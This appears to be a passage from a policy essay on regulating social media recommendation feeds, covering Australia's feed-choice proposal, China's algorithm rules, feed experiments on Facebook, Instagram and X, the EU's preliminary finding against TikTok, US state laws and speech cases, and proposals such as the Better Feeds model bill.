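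Hardly anyone outside the platforms knows how many people use these options. In August 2025, two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission invited bids for research on how often users interact with such controls, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

On 8 September 2026, Australia's government released draft legislation for a "Digital Duty of Care", which includes an initiative called "My Feed, My Way" to give every adult user a choice of default feed. Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells explain in their media release, *My feed, My Way*, that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them this choice. Users could have personalised recommendations or opt out and see "the friends and creators they choose to follow".

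People over 16 would get the choice, since Australia already bars younger children from social media accounts. The duty of care also covers harmful content and addictive design for under-18s, and companies that breach it could face penalties of up to A$109.2 million. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, would enforce the duty.

An active choice has one clear advantage over the European approach because a notification would also put the question to people who keep whichever setting they are given, including those who never open a settings page. About a third of users did this in Meta's test of hidden like counts. But the release doesn't cover what happens to someone who closes the notification without answering. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that Wells has ruled out making the algorithm opt-in by default, so those people might well stay with the recommended feed.

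The release is also vague about what the other feed would look like. The Nightly describes it as chronological, but the ministers say only whose posts it would contain. Under the ministers' description, a platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. A user who opted out would then stop seeing strangers' posts, but posts from accounts they follow would be ranked as before.

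Wells says platforms would have to respect a user's choice, and Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out of algorithms* (2026) quotes Albanese promising "genuine and enduring choice". If the final law is as clear on this point, Australians won't need a court case to keep their feeds from resetting.

Some critics think the proposal doesn't go far enough. In The Nightly's *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned*, Caitlin McGrane, a social media researcher at RMIT University, compared the notification to websites' cookie pop-ups, which she said annoy people and give an "illusion of control". Her warning is fair, but cookie notices appear on almost every website and concern something most people can't see, whereas a person who picks the wrong feed will notice within a few minutes.

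The Greens want personalised feeds to be off unless people ask for them, and their leader, Sarah Hanson-Young, has proposed a separate bill to do this, according to InDaily's *Minister rejects censorship claim in algorithm opt-out* (2026). Deputy Opposition Leader Jane Hume objected that the minister would get too much power to decide what counts as online harm. Her objection applies more to the wider duty of care than to the choice of feed, which leaves the decision to the user.

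The government released the draft for consultation and said it would introduce a bill before the end of 2026. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* notes that the Opposition and One Nation, a right-wing party, oppose the plan, so the government would need the Greens' votes in the Senate. The final law could therefore have a stronger default than the government proposed.

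Neither the government's bill nor the Greens' would improve the recommended feed, whichever feed is the default. If a feed gives too much weight to clicks, switching off recommendations may be the wrong fix, because it removes the posts that a good recommender would have found along with those that clicks pushed too high.

### China's off switch and editable tags

The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the company must immediately stop providing them.

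The same article requires companies to let people select or delete the tags used to personalise their recommendations, which are labels such as "cooking" or "new parent" that the software attaches to each user. This goes further than Article 38 of the DSA because people can correct their tags without giving up personalised recommendations. Someone whose child has started school could delete "new parent" and keep "cooking".

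Article 17 doesn't specify how much a tag must count in the ranking, or whether a company may reattach a deleted tag after the user watches another baby video. Users can state a preference by editing their tags, but the company still decides how much weight to give that preference relative to their clicks.

There is little evidence on how much people use these controls. Major Chinese apps introduced off switches around the time the rules took effect, but don't appear to have published how many people turn recommendations off or edit their tags. In November 2024 the regulator began a campaign against "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that show people more and more of the same, so it evidently didn't think the existing controls had solved the problem. When Xie and Qi interviewed users of Chinese apps, most wanted something different but couldn't say what, and a list of tags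 doesn't help much with that.

### What happens when researchers switch the ranking off

These laws are based on the assumption that people would be better off if they could leave the recommended feed. Researchers have tested part of this by switching randomly chosen people to chronological feeds. The best-known test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months, some kept the usual ranking and others saw the newest posts first.

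The chronological feed cut time spent by about 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Instagram users spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. These are large reductions from a single setting for somebody who wants to spend less time on one app, but they also give platforms a strong reason to make the setting hard to find.

The share of untrustworthy content rose by about 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, but the amount people saw rose less because they saw less content overall. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time on each platform, the amount of untrustworthy content rose by about 36 percent on Facebook ($1.7\times0.8=1.36$) and 8 percent on Instagram ($1.2\times0.9=1.08$). People on both platforms also saw more political content. The chronological feed wasn't worse in every respect, since Facebook users saw fewer uncivil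 posts and more posts from moderate friends.

None of this had a significant effect on political polarization, knowledge or the other main attitudes the researchers measured. Three months may be too short for such effects to appear, and everyone else on the platform still had the usual feed.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that, during part of the experiment, Meta had emergency measures in place that reduced misinformation in its usual feed. Without those measures, the difference in untrustworthy content between the usual feed and the chronological one might have been smaller.

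The people in these experiments also hadn't chosen their feed. A law would mostly affect people who want to switch, and they may benefit more from switching than the participants did. Somebody who follows 80 carefully chosen accounts, for example, will probably be happier with a chronological feed than somebody who follows 2,000 less carefully chosen ones.

### Switching off after the accounts are chosen

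A newer experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction, by about five percentage points on some questions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party users identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

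The difference probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, so it is a less independent alternative than it looks. A user who switches off recommendations after five years gets a feed that the recommender helped to choose.

The timing of the choice could therefore matter a great deal. Australia plans to notify both new and existing users of the choice, so some people would learn of it before a recommender has influenced whom they follow. European users can make the same choice on their first day, but only if they know about it.

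The experiment used X's 2023 ranking, and X has changed its weights many times since. A ranking that promoted different accounts could shift opinions in a different direction or not at all. But the explanation doesn't depend on the politics and would apply equally to a recommender that led people to follow diet influencers.

Changing part of the ranking can affect users in ways that switching it off did not. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election. The extension moved posts with hostile or antidemocratic political content up or down and otherwise kept X's ranking. People felt warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale when the extension moved these posts down,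 and colder by a similar amount when it moved them up.

Two points is a small change, and the study can't be compared directly with the Facebook one because the platform, year and length of treatment were different. Still, its result and those of the five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested suggest that a ranking with different priorities is a more promising remedy than no ranking. Neither the DSA nor the Australian proposal gives users a right to a ranking with different priorities.

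### What a yes-or-no choice can do

An off switch gives some people what they want. They may object to profiling on principle, want to see everything their friends post, or want a feed that ends. Others may prefer a duller feed because they find the recommended one hard to stop watching.

A user who wants recommendations, but with more weight on what she asked for, gains much less. Cunningham's model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose all the feeds draw on the same pool of posts, and that when a post appeared has nothing to do with how well it fits her request. The table shows how much of the largest possible improvement in fit she would get from each feed:

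| Feed | If engagement and fit correlate at 0.2 | If they correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement alone | 20% | 80% |
| Chronological | 0% | 0% |
| Equal weight on engagement and fit | 77% | 95% |

In this model, the yes-or-no choice never helps her, because the feed she wants is in the last row and the law gives her a choice between only the first two. Real chronological feeds do better than the one in the table because they contain only posts from accounts that people have chosen. Users' ratings in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues suggest that switching between the two timelines would have made little difference on average, but could have made a large difference to some people.

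Being able to turn off the recommended feed could also help people who never do. In the model of the two selves, the better a user's alternative, the fewer unwanted items the platform can add before she leaves. A good second feed in the same app would give her a better alternative without separating her from her friends, so it could force the platform to improve the recommended feed.

How well these laws work depends on how good the second feed is, and the same company designs both feeds. The Dutch court ordered better access to the second feed and a choice that lasts. Those changes make the feed easier to use, but a platform can still fill it with whatever is popular or remove features from it. EDRi found that the second feed on YouTube's home page was a blank page with a button for going back, which gives users very little reason to choose it over the recommended feed.

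## Should regulators decide how much engagement may count?

Giving users the right to switch to a second feed does not change the recommended feed, which most people keep using. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommended feed itself breaks the law. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to pick videos. Officials said they knew of no other regulator in the world that had brought such a case (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

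### The finding against TikTok

The case rests on two duties that the DSA places on very large platforms. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including how a recommender's design contributes. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Neither article limits how much weight a recommender may give engagement, so the Commission challenges the ranking indirectly, by arguing that the ranking creates a risk to mental health that TikTok has neither properly assessed nor reduced.

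The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the risk of a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if that content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), adds that TikTok treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest". Treating them this way is the mistake in the model of the two selves, where a platform can't tell whether people wanted what they watched.

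According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They also studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in how such systems are designed. They chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's own rules, such as clips in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Nobody would remove one of these videos as harmful on its own, but the Commission is concerned about chains of hundreds or thousands of them.

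TikTok already has software, which it calls "dispersion", to break up series of similar videos, but the Commission found it ineffective. According to Martin, the Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, the cause is the ranking, which puts viewing time ahead of users' "choice to see less of certain content".

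TikTok made the Commission's job easier with its own 2025 risk report, which Isola examined. In it, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, but the rating covers a whole category of risks. Part of the evidence for the improvement is the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. That number can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. The report also gives no figure for how much repetition is too much.

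TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. It had not formally replied by 16 November, when Dittmer (2026), of Amnesty International, wrote *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, possibly next year, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The case could also end in a settlement, as another part of the same proceedings did in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency.

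Outsiders can't check the Commission's tests, because officials keep the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The public evidence supports only part of the finding. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, "Not Interested" worked even on videos that the accounts had watched first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that viewing time generally outweighs the button. But the rejected topic sometimes came back once an account stopped pressing the button and began watching again, which fits the claim that the effect wears off.

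### What dropping viewing time would do

The Commission wants more reliance on explicit preferences, no use of viewing time, controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. Dropping viewing time means a regulator has set one of the weights in the ranking score to zero.

Suppose a feed scores videos by giving 0.02 points for each predicted second of viewing and 5 points multiplied by the chance of a like. A teenager will probably watch a video about extreme dieting for 40 seconds and has a 2 percent chance of liking it. The same teenager will probably watch a guitar lesson for 20 seconds and has a 6 percent chance of liking it. The diet video scores $0.8+0.1=0.9$ and the guitar lesson $0.4+0.3=0.7$, so the diet video ranks first. Without viewing time, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3, and the guitar lesson ranks first.

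This protects a teenager who watches diet videos without liking them, but not one who likes every diet video she sees. If she also asked for more, a rule that gave more weight to explicit preferences could make things worse for her. The Commission's complaint is about harm, but its main remedy relies on preferences, so it will work for people who want to get out of a rabbit hole and probably not for those who don't.

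Adding viewing time to YouTube's ranking in 2012 improved long-run retention, so a regulator writing rules in 2013 might well have required platforms to use it. Most viewers press no feedback buttons, so a platform that ignored how long they watched would know much less about them. If a rule restricted the use of viewing time, platforms could use close substitutes, such as whether someone finished or replayed a video, unless the rule covered those too.

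### Rules for children in the European Union

European rules on engagement have gone furthest for children. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, which is too vague to settle how platforms should rank content. In July 2025 the Commission issued more detailed guidelines, which advise platforms to give children's explicit signals priority over signals from their behaviour. The guidelines aren't binding, but they serve as a "reference" for judging whether a platform complies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*.

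The European Parliament went further in November 2025, when its members called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). An earlier committee text also asked that recommenders not show minors content based on profiling (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). Together, the two demands would leave very little to personalise a feed with, because even a stored list of a child's own requests is arguably a profile.

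In response, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Most news coverage was about the minimum age of 15 for opening one's own social media account, but the largest part of the draft, which has more than 40 articles, concerns design, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Article 9, for example, would ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks.

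Press accounts differ on how strictly the provision limits engagement signals. Martin reports that platforms could not rely "solely on engagement signals" to recommend content to children, and that officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that recommenders must "drop implicit engagement signals for minors". Under Martin's account, TikTok could keep using children's viewing time as long as it also used something other than engagement signals. Under Rijo's, it couldn't use minors' viewing time at all, though it might still use likes, which children give deliberately.

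The draft could change adults' feeds too. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the design duties apply unless a provider has established through age assurance that a user is over 18. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore get the ranking meant for children. Some adults might prefer that ranking, but refusing an age check would be an odd way to choose how a feed weighs their clicks against their requests. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law.

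### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November, five days after the TikTok finding, the Commission proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks (rewards for coming back every day) can encourage compulsive use, and would mainly require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent favoured letting people opt in. People who answer such consultations are hardly typical, but existing controls are little used, which is a good reason to share her worry about an off switch.

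The act would affect the trade-off weight mostly indirectly. If fewer people have autoplay on, viewing time becomes a somewhat better sign of interest, because people chose more of what they watched. Article 10 would also ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a blacklist would cover repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. That would probably rule out an app asking users every evening whether they were sure about reducing the weight on engagement.

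EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position yet.

### Feed laws in the United States

In the United States, the states have acted first, and their feed laws also focus on minors. A 2024 California law prohibits platforms from algorithmically recommending posts to under-18s without parental consent. In September 2026 the state went further and banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, as part of a package of 13 bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Penalties reach $50,000 per child, and only the state can enforce the ban, according to *California fines platforms up to $50,000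 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026).

New York passed its own law in 2024. From early 2027, platforms there must confirm users' ages and stop recommending content to minors based on their personal data, according to MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026). Utah tried to ban autoplay and endless scrolling for minors, but a federal judge blocked its law in September 2024.

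The California and New York laws restrict personalisation rather than engagement. A feed that ranks posts by their popularity among all users could still comply, as it can under the DSA's rule on feeds without profiling. The laws may also restrict the use of stated preferences. California's 2024 law and New York's both make exceptions for posts that a minor has specifically requested and for authors they have chosen, but a standing request such as "posts that teach me something" fits those exceptions much less clearly. A 15-year-old could therefore lose the ability to shape her feed through such requests as well as through her clicks.

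The 2024 laws let parents consent to the personalised feed, which gives a role to someone besides platforms, users and regulators. A parent may know that a child is struggling with food, which no regulator could. But parents can only accept or refuse the platform's ranking, and can't set its weights either.

Meta, which is challenging the 2024 law, told a court in August 2026 that without prompt relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026). In October California's attorney general asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold the restrictions. He has called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). Google, Meta and TikTok are also challenging the ban for under-16s. Calvert's *Banning Personalized Social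 Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026) calls the ban deeply flawed and urges the courts to block it.

### When is a ranking weight speech?

The companies' main argument is that choosing and ordering posts is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice*, on Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

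In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that an algorithm might get less protection if it just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

Real feeds fall between the two descriptions, because their ranking scores add up both kinds of term. A weight that pushes down abusive posts applies the platform's own standard, so the case for protecting it is strong. A weight on predicted viewing time looks more like the feeds in the footnote. A platform could reasonably argue that choosing viewing time over likes is itself a judgment about which posts deserve attention, since the data don't determine that choice. Yet platforms have told the public for years that they only give people what they want, and a feed that fits that description gets less protection in court.

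It is harder to say whether the weight given to a user's written request is the platform's editorial choice, because the platform built the model that interprets the request but the user decided what to ask for. A law that made platforms follow such requests would look more like requiring a business to fill a customer's order than like telling an editor what to print, though no court has settled the question.

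Even if a weight is speech, a government may sometimes regulate it. Courts usually uphold a rule that applies regardless of what posts are about if it serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. They apply a far stricter test to rules that single out particular subjects, and few laws pass it. A ban on using viewing time to rank posts for minors would therefore be more likely to be upheld than a requirement to show minors fewer videos about sadness, though the second rule is closer to what worries people.

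NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked the Ninth Circuit to block California's 2024 law, and in September 2025 the court declined to block most of it. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about each platform's algorithm, which a trade group couldn't supply for its members. The companies now have to argue for themselves that their feeds are expressive, which may require them to reveal more about their weights than they would like.

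The speech argument can also expose platforms to lawsuits. US law generally protects platforms from being sued over what their users post. In August 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a mother to sue TikTok over a choking "challenge" video it had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, that protection doesn't cover them. The Fourth Circuit was more protective of Facebook's ranking in 2025, so the law differs by region.

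Settlements avoid the constitutional question because a company can agree to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose. In late August 2026, Meta accepted child-safety rules in a court-enforced settlement. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director, argues in *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that the deal proves the requirements are feasible, but that they wouldn't survive constitutional review if a law mandated them broadly. But settlements may do little to constrain ranking. Commission officials said TikTok's recent Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" as their own case.

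### People who never chose the setting

Whatever the courts decide, the case for regulators depends on showing that they would set the trade-off better than platforms or users. The best argument for them is that a feed can harm people who had no part in setting it up. If political parties write angrier posts because the ranking promotes posts that draw comments, the anger reaches voters who have never opened the app. A user who drags a slider towards engagement has no reason to consider this harm, and a platform has little reason to.

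It's hard to say how large the harm is. The party that complained to Facebook about its 2018 ranking had its own reasons to blame the algorithm. When researchers reordered feeds on X, or removed the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram, polarization changed little or not measurably. These experiments mostly measure a feed's effects on its reader, so they could easily miss its effects on authors and everyone else. Still, they provide little support for letting a regulator control every adult's feed for the sake of public debate.

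The argument for limiting engagement signals is much stronger for children. An adult can claim the right to waste an evening, but hardly anyone thinks a 12-year-old has an equal right to watch diet videos until two in the morning. Children are also less able to foresee how a feed will affect them, and a default has even more influence on someone who doesn't know it exists. These reasons don't justify relying on children's stated preferences instead, because a child who asks for diet videos is no safer than one who merely watches them.

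### Users who stay because everyone else does

A third argument applies to adults as well. Platforms may be right that each person who keeps coming back gets something they value, but that could still be misleading about users as a group.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a deactivation that would cover the other participating students at the same university too, and whether the student would want that to happen. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine real payments and deactivations. On average, users gave these answers:

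| Question | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users who are worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The usual measure of a product's value uses only the first row, which puts TikTok's value to its average user at $59 a month. The second row implies that the same person would be $28 better off if nobody at the university had it. Being the only one missing out apparently makes people worse off. Students without accounts disliked the platforms even more, and would have paid an average of $67 to have the others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

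The respondents were students of a particular age answering about one month, and some may have been expressing disapproval of social media in general. The experiment also concerned whether a platform exists, not how it ranks content. Users might feel just as trapped by a feed that followed their requests perfectly. But the results do undermine the inference from retention to consent. A long A/B test can show that people return every day, but not whether they are glad to have the app or afraid of being left out.

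A regulator can act on everyone at once, so it could help with a trap in a way that no user can. It could also help platforms that compete for time. Suppose two apps with moderate rankings each get 40 minutes of a person's evening. If one raises the weight on engagement, it gets 55 minutes and its rival gets 30. If both raise it, each gets 45. Each app gains by raising the weight whatever the other does, and once both have raised it, an app that lowers it alone loses 15 minutes. If a rule made both lower it, each would lose only five. A company that refuses to change its ranking on its own may therefore accept a rule that also binds its rivals.

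### Rules a regulator could write

Whether regulators can do this well depends a great deal on what kind of rule they write. They could fix a number, rule out a ranking that relies on engagement alone, ban a particular signal, or require a result:

| Rule | Example | How a platform could comply on paper | What the regulator has to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a number | stated preferences must have a weight of at least 0.4 | rescale the engagement scores | the entire scoring method |
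| No sole reliance | engagement can't be the only basis for ranking | add a request with a tiny weight | whether any other signal counts |
| Ban a signal | no viewing time for minors | use replays or finished videos instead | the list of inputs |
| Require a result | a topic the user rejects must stay rare | define the topic very narrowly | what appears in test accounts' feeds |

Setting a fixed weight by law is the easiest of these options to reject. In the example of the quarrel and the tides, a platform could get around a legal minimum of 0.4 by doubling its engagement scores. The legal weight would also go out of date even if the platform acted honestly, because the best weight on a signal rises as the platform gets better at predicting it. If predictions of survey answers improved, a law that fixed the old weight would hold back the signal it was meant to promote.

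A ban on relying solely on engagement avoids the problem of scale but requires very little of platforms. With a trade-off weight of 0.01, the quarrel scores 0.801 and the tides 0.509. The ranking no longer relies solely on engagement, but the user gets the same feed as before. Nearly every large platform would already comply, since most use survey predictions or "not interested" buttons. If the KIDS Act's provision turns out to ban only sole reliance, it will matter mainly as a first step.

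Banning a signal has more effect, as the example of the diet video suggests, but a platform could evade the ban. Rules of this kind also invite disputes over what counts as a stated preference. Meta's survey question about how likely people are to return for more videos, for example, asks them to predict their behaviour rather than state a preference. A pop-up that asks "More like this?" at the most gripping moment of a video would collect answers that look explicit but aren't very considered. Any rule that rewards platforms for having explicit preferences will encourage them to collect such answers.

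### What a regulator can find out

Regulators' lack of data, the usual objection to giving them this decision, is a serious problem for choosing weights but a much less serious one for checking results. A large platform runs tens of thousands of experiments a year to a regulator's none. But one Commission official told reporters that the testing of TikTok "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

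The arithmetic supports this. Measuring a small change in users' satisfaction can take millions of people, but rabbit holes should be easy to see. Suppose a rejected topic makes up 15 percent of one test account's feed when it ought to have fallen from 30. To have an 80 percent chance of telling those two shares apart, a tester needs

$$n=2.80^2\times\frac{0.30\times0.70+0.15\times0.85}{(0.30-0.15)^2}\approx 118$$

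videos from each feed. Successive recommendations depend on one another, so a careful tester would want several accounts and more videos. That is still well within the means of a public authority, or of a university department.

A required result is also more stable than a required weight. For example, a rule could require that when a user rejects a topic, its share of their feed falls to what someone with no personalisation would see and stays there for 90 days unless the user withdraws the rejection. TikTok could use any model or weights it liked, and change them every week. Judging by the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok would have reduced the share of cooking videos enough, but might not have kept it there for 90 days.

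Requiring results has problems too. Somebody must decide which videos belong to a topic, and software gets this wrong. Averages can also hide differences between users. If a topic makes up 2 percent of all recommendations, every user could be getting 2 percent, or one user in fifty could be seeing nothing else. A regulator worried about rabbit holes would have to look at the most heavily exposed users.

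The DSA also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission has to show more than that a different feed would be preferable. The law firm Slaughter and May, discussing an earlier preliminary finding against TikTok, asked whether the Commission may force a platform to redesign itself if the first effect could be "to shatter its value to content creators and advertisers". The Commission has kept its tests secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a redesign is justified, and TikTok will presumably say so when it replies.

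### Governments that want to steer the feed

The most serious objection to giving regulators this power is that some governments would use it to decide what people read. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to promote mainstream values and spread "positive energy". A democratic government would use softer language, but it could justify limiting coverage of a protest movement by calling it a rabbit hole and saying, perhaps correctly, that it makes people anxious.

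How much a rule exposes people to this risk depends on who picks the subjects. A ban on ranking by viewing time applies equally to a video about a protest and one about a cake. Dreyer observes that the KIDS Act regulates design almost exclusively, and that its requirements are largely independent of what a service shows. A duty to honour users' rejections is also fairly safe, because the user names the topic. The risk is greatest when an official has to list harmful subjects, as the Commission came close to doing when it named sadness, isolation and body image.

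The list may be worth the risk for children, especially if it is short, public and open to challenge in court. A 14-year-old who keeps watching videos about starving herself won't press "not interested", so a rule that applies only if she objects would fail the person who needs it most. Such a list is much harder to justify for adults. Dittmer wants binding standards for everyone, with feeds built on "expressly signaled preferences" by default. Users would still choose their subjects, but the change would also replace the feeds of many people who have never stated a preference and are content with what they get. They would need some other ranking to start from, and a regulator who required the change would have to specify it.

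## How could the decision be divided or delegated?

A regulator could change a ranking without specifying it, by setting the goal and leaving the platform to find weights that serve it. Platforms could also let outside services do the ranking, or let users collectively choose some of the weights.

### The law picks the goal and the platform picks the weights

The most detailed plan for setting the goal is *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The Knight-Georgetown Institute convened its 16 authors, including Stray, Iyer and Sigerson. *Better Feeds* calls for platforms to offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of them designed for "long-term value", meaning what users want when they think ahead. Platforms would also have to honour users' requests about what kinds of items to recommend or block.

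Minors would get the long-term recommender by default. If a platform didn't know enough about what serves minors in the long run, it would have to give them a feed without personalisation. Personalised feeds are worth a lot to platforms, so they would have a strong reason to find out.

Moehring and colleagues recommend the same default for adults, but only outside the United States, because of American speech law. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) includes this default for adults even though it was written for American states. The bill would also forbid platforms to make their service worse for people who use their rights under it. In the case against Meta, the Dutch court left open whether a platform may do this.

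Under the bill, engagement would count only as evidence of what users want in the long run, not as a goal that competes with their stated preferences. The bill defines value for the formula in *Choosing the Right Weights*, and the platform calculates the weights. Clicks could still get a larger weight than survey answers, as in the earlier example.

The bill would require platforms to publish the inputs to each recommender and how much each one counts. When *Better Feeds* came out, only TikTok and Snap had disclosed anything about their weights under the DSA, and both gave the most weight to engagement signals. Platforms would sort the inputs into four groups by importance, because exact weights are hard to interpret and companies could call them trade secrets. With X's roughly sixty predictions, each group would contain about fifteen. A platform could therefore cut an input's weight substantially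 without moving it to another group.

Platforms would also have to publish the targets they use to judge their product teams. The targets may reveal more than the weights, because they influence how the weights will change. A company could publish one set of targets and use another, so Moehring and colleagues want auditors to check the published ones.

### How to measure long-term value

*Better Feeds* treats what users say in controls and settings as the best evidence of long-term value. Few people use these controls, so a platform could also look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, and predict how everyone else would have answered. Surveys by outsiders could check the platform's measure of long-term value, which is probably wrong if many people regret the time they spend there. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online,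 which requires no data from the platforms.

A weakness is that each platform chooses its own measure. Moehring and colleagues insist that long-term value must be based on users' expressed wishes, but they also list daily active use among the ways a platform might track it. A platform that relied on daily use would again be maximising retention. The model bill is stricter, because it requires data that users provide or predictions based on surveys. But Meta already asks people in a survey how likely they are to come back for more videos, and a court might have to decide whether the answer expresses an aspiration or only a forecast.

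The bill's definitions also leave it unclear whether a "not interested" tap is engagement or user-provided data. Engagement includes "indications of approval or disapproval", while user-provided data includes ratings that users explicitly select, unless those ratings are engagement. A platform could argue for whichever reading suited it.

### Bills in three states and a lawsuit over an older law

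Lawmakers in Minnesota and Illinois introduced versions of the full model in early 2026, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. A bill in Alabama contained only the parts on disclosure and on honouring users' preferences. By spring, the Minnesota and Illinois bills had advanced little beyond introduction.

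The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms*, passed in 2024, comes close to requiring platforms to disclose the trade-off weight. Platforms must explain how they assess users' "expressed preferences" and how they weight them against other signals. They must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including whether people saw more content that went against their stated preferences. TikTok's alleged placebo test of its reset button involved thousands of people, so a similar test in Minnesota would fall under this rule.

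The law was due to take effect in July 2025, but NetChoice sued. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) reports the group's arguments that the law interferes with editorial decisions and would expose trade secrets. Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that companies had tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". He agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until a judge ruled on the group's request to block it, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law*. In late April 2026, MPR News (2026) reported that the judge had not yet ruled.

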